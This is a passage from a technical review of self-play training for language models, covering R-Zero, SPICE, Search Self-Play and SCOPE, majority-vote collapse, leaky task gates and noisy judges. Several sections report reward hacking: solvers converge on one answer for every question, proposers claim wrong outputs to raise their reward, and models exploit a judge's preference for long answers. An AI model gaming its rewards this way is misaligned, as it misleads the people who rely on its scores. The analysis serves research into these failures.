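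*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Designers sometimes add a term that keeps the model trying many different answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that such a term cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. The term can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so the wrong answer remains the most likely.

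### Self-training that improves and then fails

These proofs treat one question at a time. Training on thousands of questions can have a worse result, in which the model gives the same answer to all of them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw this happen without a proposer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model existing mathematics problems, hid the answers, and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority answer among its own 32 attempts.

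At first the method worked well. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on unseen competition problems matched that of a model trained with the true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at three-quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

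Under a majority-vote reward, a model that gives the same answer to every question always earns the maximum, because all its attempts agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form of this collapse, in which the model's reasoning stays mostly orderly but it inserts a repeated wrong answer at the end. Scores on coding and general knowledge barely changed after that kind of collapse, so tests on such subjects could miss it.

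Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the DAPO problems was enough to find the right moment.
- They took all the labels from the original model before training began. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without answers by how often the attempts agreed. Performance became comparable to training with true answers on the full set.

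The last remedy is hard to apply in self-play. A proposer that seeks questions with split answers steers training away from those on which a majority vote is most reliable, and R-Zero's gate rejects any question on which more than seven of the ten answers agree. R-Zero does keep its labels fixed while the solver trains, but it makes new ones from the updated solver in the next round.

Yu and colleagues used a small set of human-labelled examples to guide R-Zero's proposer and to train the solver alongside generated questions. This gained 3.0 points over R-Zero with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that needs no labels. It tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and to intervene before an error becomes dominant. The survey cautions that the reward in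 such methods still comes from the model's own answers.

### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Each of these remedies changes the rewards, the labels or the choice of questions, but the experiments do not show which matters most in a full self-play loop. Pu and colleagues tested the gate and the rewards separately. They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both roles, and the task was to predict a Python program's output.

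The solver was rewarded either for correctness, as decided by the interpreter, or for agreement among its 16 attempts. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy on eight further attempts. The researchers measured that accuracy against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed. The proposer can exploit the second option by claiming a wrong output, which makes the solver's correct answers count as failures and raises the proposer's reward.

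The gate required each program to pass the two-run check described earlier; without it, the software accepted anything it could parse as a task. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, where every valid expression has exactly one answer and the model had not seen the syntax before. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations and measured accuracy on unseen tasks.

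| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | On | 71% | 61% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | Interpreter | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
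| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, every run with the gate learned and every run without it collapsed. With the gate on, the choice of reward made only a four-point difference. In the small language, each figure in the last column comes from 150 test questions, so its standard error is about four points. The gains there with the gate on are therefore uncertain, but the falls to 38 and 18 per cent are too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen.

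Without the gate, the loop failed in two ways. When the solver's reward was agreement, its attempts converged on shared answers unrelated to the programs. Pu and colleagues tracked the agreement reward minus the true accuracy. On Python, this gap reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps, meaning the attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Bad tasks earned higher rewards than good ones, because the solver's attempts agreed most often on tasks with no clear answer.

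When the interpreter scored the solver, the trouble came from the proposer drifting into programs whose output depends on incidental details of how the computer runs them. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time it runs. The recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, and a solver that understands the program perfectly may still score zero. This cannot happen in the small language, where the two runs with an interpreter-scored solver and no gate stayed near their starting accuracy. Such scoring errors explain why a solver would stop learning better than they explain a fall from 14 per cent to almost nothing, so the Python collapse may also have other causes.

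With an agreement reward and no gate, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was based on the truth from the interpreter than when it was based on the proposer's own claim. Pu and colleagues suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts could settle on a shared answer more quickly. The evidence for faster collapse is weak. The two Python runs ended at the same level, and in the small language the run with the better-informed proposer ended 20 points higher. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs.

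Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, whatever the reward. This was true in their runs, but Shafayat and colleagues' results are evidence against it as a general rule. The DAPO problems in that study came from people and had definite answers, so they would have served the gate's purpose, yet the agreement reward still led to collapse. Different settings may explain the different outcomes. Pu and colleagues gave ten times as much weight to a penalty for drifting from the original model, and their supply of new tasks eventually ran out, so the solver was under less pressure to give the same answer to every problem.

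### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tested a gate that admitted a fraction ε of the invalid programs. Both roles used the rewards that do not depend on the interpreter. The researchers tried seven values of ε, from 0 to 1, and tracked three measures.

| Invalid programs admitted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% accuracy on the trained task; gap between agreement and truth of 0.16 in training |
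| 5% | Accuracy almost the same, at 66.8%; the gap rose to 0.44 |
| 20% | Accuracy of 65.1% |
| 40% | Accuracy of 0.4%; a broader average over several kinds of task was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% before training |
| 70% | The broader average fell below its starting level, to 30.5% from 31.6% |

As the leak increased from 20 to 40 per cent, the model lost almost all its ability at the task it was practising. The broader average obscured this loss because it included easier tasks and tasks the model had not trained on. A developer who compared that average only with its starting value would have seen a small improvement, but comparing it with the fully gated run's 61.9 per cent would have revealed the problem. The gap in training gave the earliest warning, but calculating it requires the true answers.

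The share of invalid tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and the proportion of proposals that are invalid. If half the proposals are invalid, a 20 per cent leak rate makes one in six admitted tasks invalid. If nine in ten are invalid, the same leak rate makes nearly two-thirds of admitted tasks invalid. A proposer that drifts towards invalid programs can therefore greatly increase their share of the training data, even if the leak rate stays modest.

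The researchers also tested whether a model already trained with a strict gate could cope with a small leak. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps, then admitted 5 per cent of invalid programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent without the leak. It is unclear why this did more damage than a 5 per cent leak from the start, which had done almost no harm. Differences between individual runs may be part of the reason.

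Even with a perfect gate, where the interpreter scored both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. In the strict-gate run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's late outputs qualified for training. Loosening the gate did not increase that share until after training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues therefore attribute the stagnation to a shortage of new tasks at the right difficulty, and they suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

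### Noisy verifiers on fixed tasks

A collapse at 40 per cent leakage looks severe compared with studies in which faulty verifiers did little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures on every test for every attempt at a problem.

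Inverting a whole group this way reverses every advantage, just as the wrong majority did in the 12-to-4 example. If *A* is the correct advantage and the inversion happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When *p* is 0.2, the average is 60 per cent of its normal size but still has the right direction, and when *p* is 0.5 it is zero. The results fit this reasonably well. Without corruption, training raised the average share of tests passed from about 49 to 89 per cent. The final result was less than a point lower with 20 per cent corruption, two points lower with 30 per cent, and substantially lower with 40 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses at 20 and 30 per cent. At 20 per cent corruption, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

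Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general threshold for GRPO. Let *J* be the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *p* is now the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplified model

rate of change of p = −η (J ÷ σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.6, so errors become rarer, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If *J* is negative, they become more common until they take over. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the same change of direction at zero.

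For the question with 12 shared errors, the majority label accepts every wrong answer and no correct one, so its *J* is −1, the worst possible value. A majority vote may be right on most questions and still make the model steadily worse on the others. Plesner and colleagues tested a much milder kind of error. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so a reversal in one pass could be undone in the next. A wrong majority, however, affects the same question every time and grows stronger with training.

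Pu and colleagues compare their gate with this threshold. The gate admits every valid program and a fraction ε of the invalid ones, so its *J* is 1 − ε. *J* is still 0.6 at the leak rate where accuracy collapsed, so they conclude that self-play needs a much better filter than training on fixed tasks does. The feedback from a drifting proposer makes this plausible, but the comparison mixes the gate's errors in choosing tasks with the errors in scoring answers that Rad and colleagues studied. The solver in the leak experiment also had no verifier and was rewarded for agreeing with itself, so the experiment does not separate the effect of self-play from the effect of that reward.

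An experiment that replaced the test software with language models is more relevant to open-ended work. Plesner and colleagues asked each of these judges to predict whether a program would pass its tests. The trained model's best score was 90.0 per cent with real tests, 87.1 per cent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had a single run, and the two differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made. Both could also read exact tests, which a judge of market studies would not have.

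### Why the gate needed an executor

Pu and colleagues' most hopeful result is that a solver can learn from agreement alone if the gate is strict. But the gate ran the programs, which also produced the correct answers. Anyone who can build such a gate can therefore score the solver directly, and doing so gave the best accuracy on Python. The experiment shows where a loop fails, but it does not provide a way to train without a verifier.

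R-Zero's gate needs no executor because it filters questions by how far the solver's own answers agree. The gate raised scores, but it let through more and more wrong labels and did not prevent the decline in round 4. It cannot distinguish a correct answer from an error that most of the attempts share.

Both gates would reject the heat-pump study because no two versions will match. A vote could count a single element, such as whether each study recommends entering the Polish market, but the solver would learn to give the usual recommendation whatever the figures showed. Huang and colleagues limit R-Zero to questions with objectively correct answers. A judge could instead decide which requests are clear and feasible enough to admit, as in the later system SCOPE, but a judge built from the same model as the solver may miss the same problems.

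## SPICE: questions drawn from documents the solver cannot see

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in two roles. The proposer reads a passage from a document and writes a question with its answer, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The document provides both the subject and the reference answer, so training does not need the majority vote that R-Zero depends on.

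The team from Meta and the National University of Singapore used 20,000 documents, half on mathematics and half on general subjects. For each passage, the proposer writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a question with a short answer, such as a whole number, a formula or a name. The solver attempts each question eight times, and each attempt scores 1 if its answer matches the proposer's and 0 otherwise. The matching software accepts equivalent mathematical expressions but otherwise requires an exact match.

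The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *p*:

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

The reward for a question is 1 when four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all. A badly formatted question gets −0.1. The peak is in the same place as R-Zero's but is much broader, since R-Zero's formula gives 0.5 for two successes.

That breadth creates a problem with multiple-choice questions. A solver that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the formula then gives the proposer about 0.68 on average. A question about an arbitrary detail can therefore score as a good exercise. The proposer is instructed to solve its own question and revise the options if a student could guess the answer, but no separate check enforces this.

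The paper uses a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon to show how questions changed during training. At step 50, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it invented a planet whose moon, the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The solver had to work out the distance to the star. The moon and star appear the same size, so their ratios of diameter to distance are equal, and the distance is 374,000 × 1,391,000 ÷ 3,475, or about 149.7 million kilometres. The correct option was 149.6 million, which is also the Earth's distance from the Sun, so a solver could have recognised the number and skipped the calculation.

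### Gains on four models

The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. In the "fixed proposer" column, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the documents and writes the questions, and only the solver learns.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
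| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with every model. Training the proposer seems to matter here, because the documents alone don't explain SPICE's lead. On both 8-billion-parameter models, the fixed proposer had the documents but still did worse than R-Zero, which had none.

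The paper also does not explain a pattern in its scores that is hard to attribute to chance. With the larger OctoThinker model, SPICE matches the best competing score to the decimal on seven of the eleven benchmarks, and the best competitor is not always the same.

To measure what the documents contributed, Liu, Jin and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model with and without them. It scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. By these scores, more than half of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on documents.

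Even this comparison may be flawed. The run without documents scored 40.7, as did the Absolute Zero baseline and a version of SPICE that used Absolute Zero's proposer reward. The latter two are presented as different runs but have identical scores on all eleven benchmarks. If the run without documents is also the Absolute Zero baseline, it trained on code tasks and is weak evidence of how SPICE would perform without its documents.

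Varying the documents gives better evidence that their content matters. The untrained model averaged about 40 in mathematics and 28 in general reasoning. Training with only mathematics documents raised these averages to 53.4 and 29.8, while training with only general documents raised them to 44.4 and 37.0. Each collection mainly improved the skills it covered.

SPICE produced a much smaller gain in another team's test. *CasePlay* (2026), which proposes a rival system, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,281 medical case reports. After an initial round of ordinary fine-tuning, the model averaged 63.1 on seven medical and scientific benchmarks. R-Zero lowered this average to 62.4, while SPICE raised it to 63.7 and the paper's own system raised it to 66.2.

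The researchers found that SPICE's questions covered only about a third of the text in the reports, because the proposer kept asking about the most obvious clues. Difficulty was also a poor guide to quality, since 31 per cent of the questions that the solver got right half the time scored 0.6 or lower on a rubric for reasoning depth, use of several clues and plausible options. *CasePlay* therefore first lists up to four clinical points in each report, then makes the proposer ask about each in turn, and adds the rubric scores to its reward.

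### What a hidden document adds

Liu, Jin and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without documents plateaus early. Errors in generated questions and answers build up because nothing outside the model can correct them. When the proposer and solver have the same information, it is also hard for the proposer to generate questions that challenge the solver, so its questions become simpler and more repetitive.

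A reference answer from a document can correct an error that most attempts share. Suppose six of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and two give the right one. A majority vote would reinforce the wrong answer. SPICE gives the correct answers a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0. Its version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward of 0.25 without dividing by the standard deviation, so the correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

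This works only if the proposer read the passage correctly. The answer to an early question, like the Moon's diameter, is in the text, but the proposer had to derive the answer to the later one. SPICE checks only the format and does not report how often the reference answers were right, although R-Zero reports this for its labels. So as the questions move from looking up facts to reasoning, the document provides less assurance that the reference answers are correct.

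Documents also teach the solver new facts only indirectly, because training reinforces answers that the solver produces itself. If an answer is an obscure number that the solver never produces, all eight attempts fail and the solver learns nothing from the question. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by listing the answer among the options, so the solver can learn it from a lucky guess. For other questions, the document mostly determines what the solver practises and which of its existing answers are reinforced.

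### Learnable information

AlphaZero learned to play Go from only the rules, which contradicts the claim that a closed loop can only rehearse what the model already knows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this conflict to standard information theory, in which a fixed calculation can't add information to its input. That is true for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of the rules at once. But for a learner with limited computing power, calculation can reveal patterns that the learner could not have found by itself.

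Liu, Qi and colleagues build their theory of self-play on this idea. They take a learner with a limited number of parameters and limited computing time, and look for the model *P* that makes the following sum as small as possible for the data *X*:

|P| + average of log(1 ÷ P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model's predictions. At the minimum, the first term is the *learnable information*, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, and the second is what still looks random to this learner. A page of one repeated letter has little of either. A page of random letters has almost no learnable information but a lot of randomness. Working software has plenty of learnable information, because a model needs many reusable patterns to predict it.

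Researchers can estimate the quantity from a training run by recording the model's error on each piece of data before training on it, subtracting the finished model's error on the same piece, and adding up the differences. If the errors on four successive tokens were 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits and the finished model's error was 2 bits on each, the total would be 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. The total would be close to zero both for random text, where the error stays high, and for trivial text, where it stays low. This is a reason to prefer tasks of medium difficulty, since tasks that are far too hard look like noise to the solver.

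On this account, self-play works because proposing, solving and verifying are not equally difficult. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore choose the primes and give the solver only the product, and a verifier can check the answer by multiplying. All three roles can share one network, and a weak proposer and verifier can still train a stronger solver. Liu, Qi and colleagues add that the solver's progress must then carry over to the proposer and verifier, or the tasks will become too easy and the feedback too crude.

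One suggestion is that judging an answer is much easier than producing one in mathematics, only slightly easier in correcting grammar, and perhaps harder in healthcare. The heat-pump study is probably closer to healthcare, since judging its forecast may take as much expertise as making one.

A hidden document gives the proposer an advantage over the solver in access to information rather than in computation. Liu, Qi and colleagues cite SPICE as evidence that this can help, but they criticise its fixed collection of documents, which they expect the solver to exhaust. They recommend that the proposer look for new documents on subjects where the solver keeps failing. *WIST* (2026) also hides its documents from the solver, but gathers them from the web. According to the theory, the model's size or thinking time should also grow as the data become richer.

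### How well the evidence supports the theory

Liu, Qi and colleagues ran two small experiments with the three kinds of code question from Absolute Zero. In the first, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained far more of it than deduction or abduction tasks. Consistent with this, removing induction tasks lowered Absolute Zero's scores. In the second, the learnable information in the tasks fluctuated sharply as self-play continued, instead of rising.

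These results fit the theory but do not test its main claim, that self-play keeps improving only if learnable information keeps rising. Neither experiment used documents or deliberately raised the learnable information to see whether the solver improved for longer. The measured information also rose and then fell as the solver grew, which complicates the argument for larger models. The researchers attribute the fall to large models memorising the data instead of finding patterns in it.

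The measure also does not show whether the patterns a model learns will help with any particular task, as Finzi and colleagues warn. Liu, Qi and colleagues make the same point about their own work, and add that their method for closing the gap between the roles currently works only where answers are easy to verify.

### Search Self-Play: checking a question against its sources

SPICE gives its proposer a passage, whereas *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives its proposer an answer and has it search for facts from which to build a question. In one example, the proposer received "Castle Drogo" and looked up the architect, his work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, and a garden they had created together. It then asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who, with Jekyll, created the garden at Hestercombe House. The solver has to find the answer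 with its own searches. During training, both roles search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, so an impossible question would earn the maximum. To prevent this, a question enters training only if a model can give the original answer from the documents that the proposer found, without searching.

The researchers noticed that a proposer could still write questions that only make sense alongside its source documents. Given five biographies, it could ask who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible to answer from the whole of Wikipedia. The researchers therefore mix four unrelated documents into the evidence, so that a question has to identify its subject.

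| Check on proposed questions | General questions | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Across seven benchmarks, the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 41.5 to 49.5, while training only the solver raised it to 44.2. A 32-billion-parameter model gained less, going from 55.1 to 58.5.

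Lu and colleagues describe this as training without supervision, but the 50,000 starting answers come from public training sets, including those of two of the test benchmarks. By default, a separate 32-billion-parameter model checks the questions, so a small solver gets help from a much larger model. A language model also judges whether the solver's answer means the same as the original, although this is far easier for a castle's name than for an essay. The gate shows that the evidence is sufficient but doesn't show that the question needs all of it, a weakness that the audit in *Dr. Free* found in a similar system.

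*SPARK* (2026) tries to make the connections between facts checkable. It turns scientific papers into a network of facts and builds questions along paths through it. It reports better results than self-play on plain documents, and the lead grows as questions involve more links.

### Short answers and finished work

All these systems depend on an answer short enough to match. SPICE's instructions limit text answers to three words and tell the proposer to avoid explanations. From a completed study of the Polish heat-pump market, the proposer could ask how many units were sold in a given year or have the solver calculate a growth rate, but it could not ask the solver to write the study, because that task has no single answer to match. A model could instead use the document to write a rubric for grading longer answers, as *SCOPE* (2026) does.

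A finished document also leaves out most of the work that produced it. The study would include the final demand forecast but probably not the two forecasts the consultants abandoned, or why they stopped trusting an early sales figure. A solver trained on questions about the result gets no practice making those decisions.

*π-Play* (2026) recovers part of a process by recording the steps the proposer took to build a question. It uses those steps to guide the solver token by token, which gives more detailed feedback than a single mark for the final answer. But the steps show how the proposer got from one fact to a question about another, and a consultant who starts with a client's request has no known answer to work back from.

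## SCOPE: a model that writes and applies its own grading criteria

*SCOPE*, which Wai-Chung Kwan and three colleagues published in May 2026, trains models on long answers, summaries, plans and essays, where SPICE's exact matching would not work. It trains both the proposer and the solver, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each task, the judge writes a rubric from documents that the solver does not receive, then grades the solver's attempts against it.

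### From an article to a score

The first half of a round trains the proposer:

1. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article, makes one to three searches for related material, and writes a task that should need what it found.
2. The judge checks that the task names its subject clearly enough for a researcher to find it, and that the task has something to do with the article.
3. The judge writes three to five criteria, each a single sentence with a single requirement.
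4. The solver attempts the task eight times. It sees only the task, though its own searches may turn up the same article.
5. The judge gives each criterion 1 if the attempt fully meets it and 0 otherwise. Its instructions tell it to give 0 when in doubt.

In the second half, the updated proposer writes new tasks and the solver tries each one four times. The solver then trains with GRPO on about 5,000 of the tasks with a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8.

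The score of an attempt is

g = Σ wₖbₖ ÷ Σ wₖ

where bₖ is the mark for criterion *k* and wₖ is its weight. Kwan and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the score is simply the share of criteria met. One task asked for a summary of David Tuckman's plans for a basketball arena in Bellevue, Washington. The judge's three criteria covered the $150 million project and its proposal in 2001, the team's role as the arena's main tenant, and Tuckman's purchase of the franchise for $125,000 in 2003. A summary that left out the purchase would score 2/3.

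The proposer's main reward depends on the mean score ḡ of the eight attempts:

difficulty reward = max(0, 1 − |ḡ − ½| ÷ ½)

A task with a mean rubric score of 0.5 earns a difficulty reward of 1, a mean of 0.8 earns 0.4, and a mean of 1.0 earns 0. R-Zero uses the same formula, but with agreement between answers instead of the rubric score. A task that fails any of the judge's checks earns no difficulty reward.

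The proposer's tasks changed during training. Given an article on the cargo ship *El Faro*, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, the proposer at first wrote questions about which hurricane it was and how many crew members died. By the third round, it looked up the official investigation and wrote a question about whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure.

But a mean of 0.5 does not guarantee that the solver can learn anything. If a rubric has four criteria, two so general that every attempt meets them and two so obscure that none does, all eight attempts score 0.5. The proposer gets the full reward and the task passes the filter, but GRPO has no learning signal because the scores are equal. Kwan and colleagues justify their reward by noting that scores with a mean of μ have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which is largest at one half. But the variance reaches that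 limit only if every attempt scores either 0 or 1.

*Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring difficulty one criterion at a time. For each criterion, the proposer receives a reward of 1 minus the solver's average mark, or zero if no attempt meets the criterion. The task in the example would therefore earn zero. The system takes half its training tasks from an existing collection, so it is not a complete alternative to SCOPE.

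### Results against curated prompts

Kwan and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with 20 training steps per role in each round. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections, with rubrics from much stronger models. The same frozen judge graded the attempts in both cases, so the main difference was where the tasks and rubrics came from. They tested the models on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven sets of short factual questions, allowing up to five search turns per task.

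| Starting model | Open-ended: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE | Short questions: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

On the open-ended tests, the two kinds of training produce about the same scores. SCOPE leads by 1.4 and 1.6 points on the Qwen models and trails by 0.5 on OLMo, and the paper reports no repeat runs to show how much these differences vary by chance. Similar scores are still a good result for SCOPE, because the other method used rubrics from stronger models.

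Training on curated data can do better than this baseline, though. DR Tulu, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen3 model using rubrics from GPT-4.1, averaged 44.1 when it had to use SCOPE's search tool. It beat SCOPE on one deep-research benchmark (70.1 to 57.6) but scored much lower on creative writing (4.4 to 28.4).

Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably came from learning how to search over several turns, rather than from better research or writing. Kwan and colleagues leave the untrained model out of one of their analyses because it had not yet learned this. More than half of Qwen2.5's gain (6.5 of 10.4 points) came in the first round, when it was learning the format. A control model rewarded only for correct format would show how much of the gain came from learning the format, as it did for Self-Questioning Language Models, but the paper doesn't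 include one.

Later gains are easier to interpret: the solver got better at both finding material and using it. SCOPE paired the first-round Qwen3 solver's searches with the third-round solver's answer-writing, and vice versa. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, the third-round searches added 3.6 points and the third-round answer-writing added 0.9. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about scholarly literature, they added 2.2 and 3.5 points respectively.

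All three models also improved at creative writing, whereas training on curated prompts made two of them worse at it. Kwan and colleagues take this as a sign that skills learned from factual tasks transfer to other kinds of writing. Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation, that the gain depended on practice at writing. When they removed essays, articles and reports from the training tasks, Qwen3's creative-writing score fell to 20.3, below the 24.9 it had before any training.

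Over six rounds of training, Qwen3's average score kept rising, from 43.1 after round 3 to 44.8 after round 6. The gains shrank with each of the last rounds, to only 0.4 points in the sixth. R-Zero's scores had begun to decline by its fourth round, but its rounds and tests were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Removing the safeguards

The researchers also removed parts of the system from the Qwen3 run.

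| Version | Open-ended average after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Proposer frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| No quality checks on tasks | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

When the proposer was frozen, the solver gained only 0.8 points in the second and third rounds, compared with 3.4 when both roles kept learning. The frozen proposer's tasks became too easy, and the solver's mean score on them rose to 0.71. Training the proposer matters more in SCOPE than in Absolute Zero, perhaps because Absolute Zero's untrained proposer still had a changing set of earlier tasks in its prompt.

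Without the quality checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article. These tasks still earned the difficulty reward, which depended only on their producing middling scores. After training, the model performed about as well as it had at the start.

The length penalty had the largest effect. It multiplies the rubric score by a factor *L*, which is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and 0.05 for answers of 2,048 tokens or more. For an answer of *n* tokens in between,

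L = 0.05 + 0.475 × (1 + cos(π(n − 1024) ÷ 1024))

At 1,536 tokens, *L* is 0.525, so an answer of that length that meets every criterion gets about the same reward as a short one that meets half of them. Without the penalty, Qwen3's answers kept getting longer. Reasoning and answer share a fixed amount of space, so the model shortened its reasoning to make room, and training eventually collapsed.

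Kwan and colleagues blame the judge's preference for long answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such preferences as bias in a simple model, where a judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise averages out over more attempts, but the bias consistently favors the same kind of answer, so training can exploit it.

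A better rubric reduces length bias but doesn't remove it. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Yu, Mou and colleagues gave nine judges 50 comparisons designed to test for this bias. Without a rubric, the judges picked the better answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. With a rubric, they did so in 66 to 82 per cent.

Even an unbiased judge could encourage long answers. SCOPE's instructions ask only for positive criteria, such as mentioning the price of the franchise, so every extra paragraph is another chance to meet one, and no criterion deducts marks for padding. The penalty would therefore be needed even if the judge improved.

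### Writing criteria and applying them

Kwan and colleagues tested how good the judge has to be at writing criteria and at applying them. They trained the Qwen3 solver from round 1 for one more round, using models of 4 to 32 billion parameters for one job and the usual 8-billion-parameter model for the other. Changing the model that applied the criteria moved the final average by only 0.7 points. Changing the model that wrote them mattered more. A 4-billion-parameter writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, although a 32-billion-parameter writer raised it by just 0.5.

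The smallest model's rubrics show why. For the arena task, its criteria required the key events and Tuckman's motives, which almost any answer on the subject would cover. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria required specific dates and sums. Specific criteria are harder to write because the writer has to pick out what matters in the document, but even a small model can check whether an answer mentions $125,000.

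The test was too short to show that accurate marking is unimportant. It lasted only 20 solver steps, which gave the solver little time to find the marker's weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for much longer, with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

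On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. SCOPE's main runs stopped after 60 solver steps, so they may have ended before a similar decline could appear, although steps in the two studies are not the same size.

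Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a marker. It agreed with the panel's majority on only 62 per cent of medical criteria and 68 per cent of scientific ones, and nearly all its errors were too generous. Its design and instructions differed from those of the models in SCOPE, so its error rates do not apply directly to them. But if markers from one family share a tendency to be generous, replacing a small one with a large one would change little, so the small effect in Kwan and colleagues' test would not show that the marking was right.

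### Was SCOPE first?

Kwan and colleagues describe SCOPE as the first system to extend data-free self-play to open-ended tasks. They say all earlier data-free systems needed either answers that a rule can check or an outside reward model. Three earlier systems that they don't cite weaken that claim.

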